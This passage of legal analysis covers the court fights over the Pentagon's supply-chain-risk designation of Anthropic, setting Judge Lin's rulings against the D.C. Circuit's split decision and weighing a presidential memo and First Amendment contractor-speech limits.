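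Lin rejected a few of Anthropic's claims. One was that Trump had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had not shown more than that. She also rejected claims against several bodies that had done nothing to carry out Trump's order, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration. Finally, she rejected an administrative law claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because they had taken only interim steps.

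Because Anthropic lost on presidential power, a company challenging the memo's termination provision would have trouble arguing that Trump cannot give agencies general instructions about whom to buy from. The company would do better to challenge a particular termination.

Lin repeated in August that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", which her critics tend to overlook. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin allowed, but a much weaker reason to call the supplier an adversary.

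### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On March 11 it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went ahead. It pointed out that the Pentagon was forbidding contractors to use Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it to the Pentagon. The court refused on April 8. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

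The same three judges heard arguments on May 19. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said. Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously.

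Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to reconsider. On June 4, the day before Trump signed the memo, the company told the court that the Pentagon had answered. The Pentagon evidently refused, because the designation stayed in place and the judges soon combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic.

On September 25, the court denied both petitions 2-1. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to build Claude into its information systems, directly or through contractors, would pose a risk covered by the statute. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would "manipulate" Claude's design, a finding that closely follows the looser wording of section 4713. Katsas considered it Hegseth's job to balance the risks from a new technology.

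The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the designation resulted from the company's refusal to agree to contract terms, not from its speech, according to *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), on the law professors' blog hosted by Reason. The majority also accepted the Pentagon's claim that urgent national security needs justified acting immediately, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

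Henderson dissented, and almost certainly thought that Anthropic did not fall within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case reports that she thought it did, but that was the majority's position and it conflicts with what she said in May. There is a good textual argument that Anthropic falls outside the definition. It lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, which are all hostile acts, so "otherwise manipulate" arguably means other hostile acts, and not a developer's ordinary choices about how its model should behave.

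### How the courts reached opposite results

The rulings differ partly because the judges reviewed different things. Lin reviewed a presidential order covering the whole government, a ban on private business that nobody could defend, and a designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a designation, which looks much more like a purchasing decision. The statutes also differ, so a court could consistently find that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under section 3252 but is a "person" who might manipulate a product under section 4713.

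The courts also required different amounts of evidence. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but she wanted some "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied with a reasonable fear, based on the company's influence over the model during training and on its past behavior.

The two courts' findings about motive still conflict. Both considered Michael's assessment, but Lin concluded that speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the majority in the other court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The February 27 posts fit Lin's account better, and the ultimatum fits the majority's. It is possible that Hegseth would have designated Anthropic even if it had refused quietly, and that the public argument made the punishment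 broader and angrier.

The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so unpredictability alone cannot justify singling out Anthropic. The majority's reasoning therefore depends on distrust, which came largely from the company's negotiating position. If that is enough, any AI developer that argues with the Pentagon over terms could become a supply-chain risk, because every developer can shape its model before delivery. CCIA, one of the trade associations that had supported Anthropic, raised a similar worry in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the precedent troubling and warning of more uncertainty for contractors.

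### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Later that month, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, a group of former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

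Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but three cases are weak evidence of how often it does. The case was still open in mid-November, and no decision on the request seems to have become public by early December.

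The panel delayed the formal effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The delay gives Anthropic little relief because the court never suspended the section 4713 designation, which the Pentagon has been able to enforce since March.

It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment. It normally has 60 days from the entry of judgment to appeal, so the deadline would have fallen in late October at the earliest. Its appeal of the March injunction was already before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, but both sides had agreed to pause it until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the two disagreed about whether the government had retaliated, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

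For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may stop using Claude for reasons of their own, but not because of Trump's February post.

### Whether the memo offers a second route

Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI center, and Tillipman, the procurement expert, discussed the memo with Freedberg in June, when Lin's injunction was in force and the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled. Shanahan thought the memo gave the government a second chance to cancel Anthropic's contracts if it lost in court. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to work.

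They may have been thinking of different things. Courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it had at the time, so a memo Trump signed in June could hardly justify the designations Hegseth made in March. If Tillipman meant that the memo would not win the lawsuits for the government, she was right, and neither court seems to have relied on it.

Shanahan's point is stronger if it concerns a new decision. An agency that ended a contract for convenience would avoid most of the problems that Lin identified. It would not have to find that Anthropic was an adversary, consider less intrusive measures or explain the decision to Congress. It would also not have to call the company a national security risk, so a due process claim would be harder to win, especially if Anthropic could still compete for other work. Anthropic could still contest the termination, but it would probably not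 get the contract back.

But the government already had this option. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed that the Pentagon had used section 4713 instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Lin's March injunction expressly left those channels open, more than two months before Trump signed the memo. The memo adds only an instruction to use them and a policy reason to cite, and these might embolden a hesitant official.

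Invoking the memo's termination provision also has a disadvantage for the government, because the official has to find a pattern of conduct and would be relying on much the same evidence that Lin found unpersuasive. An official can end a contract for convenience without accusing anyone, so a careful agency lawyer might well advise leaving the memo out of the termination notice.

It is unclear how many contracts are left to cancel. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But government lawyers told Lin that nobody had terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and she attributed this to her injunction. The injunction may have restored some agreements, or the lawyers may have meant those with other agencies. In either case, the Pentagon has less urgent need of a second route, because the September 25 ruling lets it rely on section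 4713. The memo would matter more if the full D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. It could also matter at agencies such as the State and Energy Departments, which run some national security systems but cannot rely on Hegseth's designation.

### The limits on punishing a contractor's speech

An ordinary termination would still be subject to the First Amendment. In the leading case, *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler lost his county contract after publicly criticizing the county commissioners. The Supreme Court ruled that the government may not end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech on matters of public concern, even if it could have ended the contract for no reason.

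The rule gives the government more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech than to an ordinary citizen's. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well, an approach the Supreme Court developed for public employees in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin decided that this approach did not apply to the actions against Anthropic, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go far beyond managing a contract. The government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* covers only decisions to keep or end contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* too, but she relied heavily on the breadth of the measures. That part of her reasoning would not apply if the government ended a single contract.

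The outcome would depend on why the agency acted. If the Pentagon ended a contract because another model was better, or because it needed a use that Anthropic's terms prohibited, Anthropic would probably lose in either court. The D.C. Circuit majority does not consider refusing a term to be speech, and Lin accepts that the Pentagon may choose suppliers whose terms it likes. If an official ended the contract because Amodei had criticized the administration on television, *Umbehr* would protect Anthropic unless the government could show that it would have ended the contract anyway or that the criticism seriously disrupted its work.

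Cases between these are difficult because a company usually explains its refusals. Lin counted Anthropic's explanations of its two restrictions as protected speech, even those in private emails. An official who cites "a pattern of conduct" might mean the refusals, the explanations or both. The memo does not distinguish between them, so to be safe, an agency would have to identify specific conduct, such as cutting off a service, that was unrelated to what the company said.

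Anthropic would also have a harder time proving motive. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about an executive order that federal employees' unions had called retaliatory. The unions lost because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and contained no hostile language, and a few hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were not enough. NSPM-11 looks much more like that order than like Trump's February post. It does not name Anthropic or insult anyone, and the Fact Sheet is equally restrained.

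The history would still count against the government for a while. If an agency dropped Anthropic under the memo and cited only events from before February 27, a judge could easily see the termination as a continuation of the earlier punishment. Lin was already suspicious of the government's changing explanations. She also noted that it had never withdrawn Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to give new contracts to companies that ignored it.

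Government lawyers have not fully accepted the limit. At the summary judgment hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no and did not want to rule out making the argument in a future case. Lin wrote that existing law rules out that argument.

The protection's practical weakness is that a company has to find out why it lost the work. Trump and Hegseth supplied much of Anthropic's evidence by posting their reasons online. A company has far less to show a judge when an official sends a short notice of termination for convenience or buys a different model next time.
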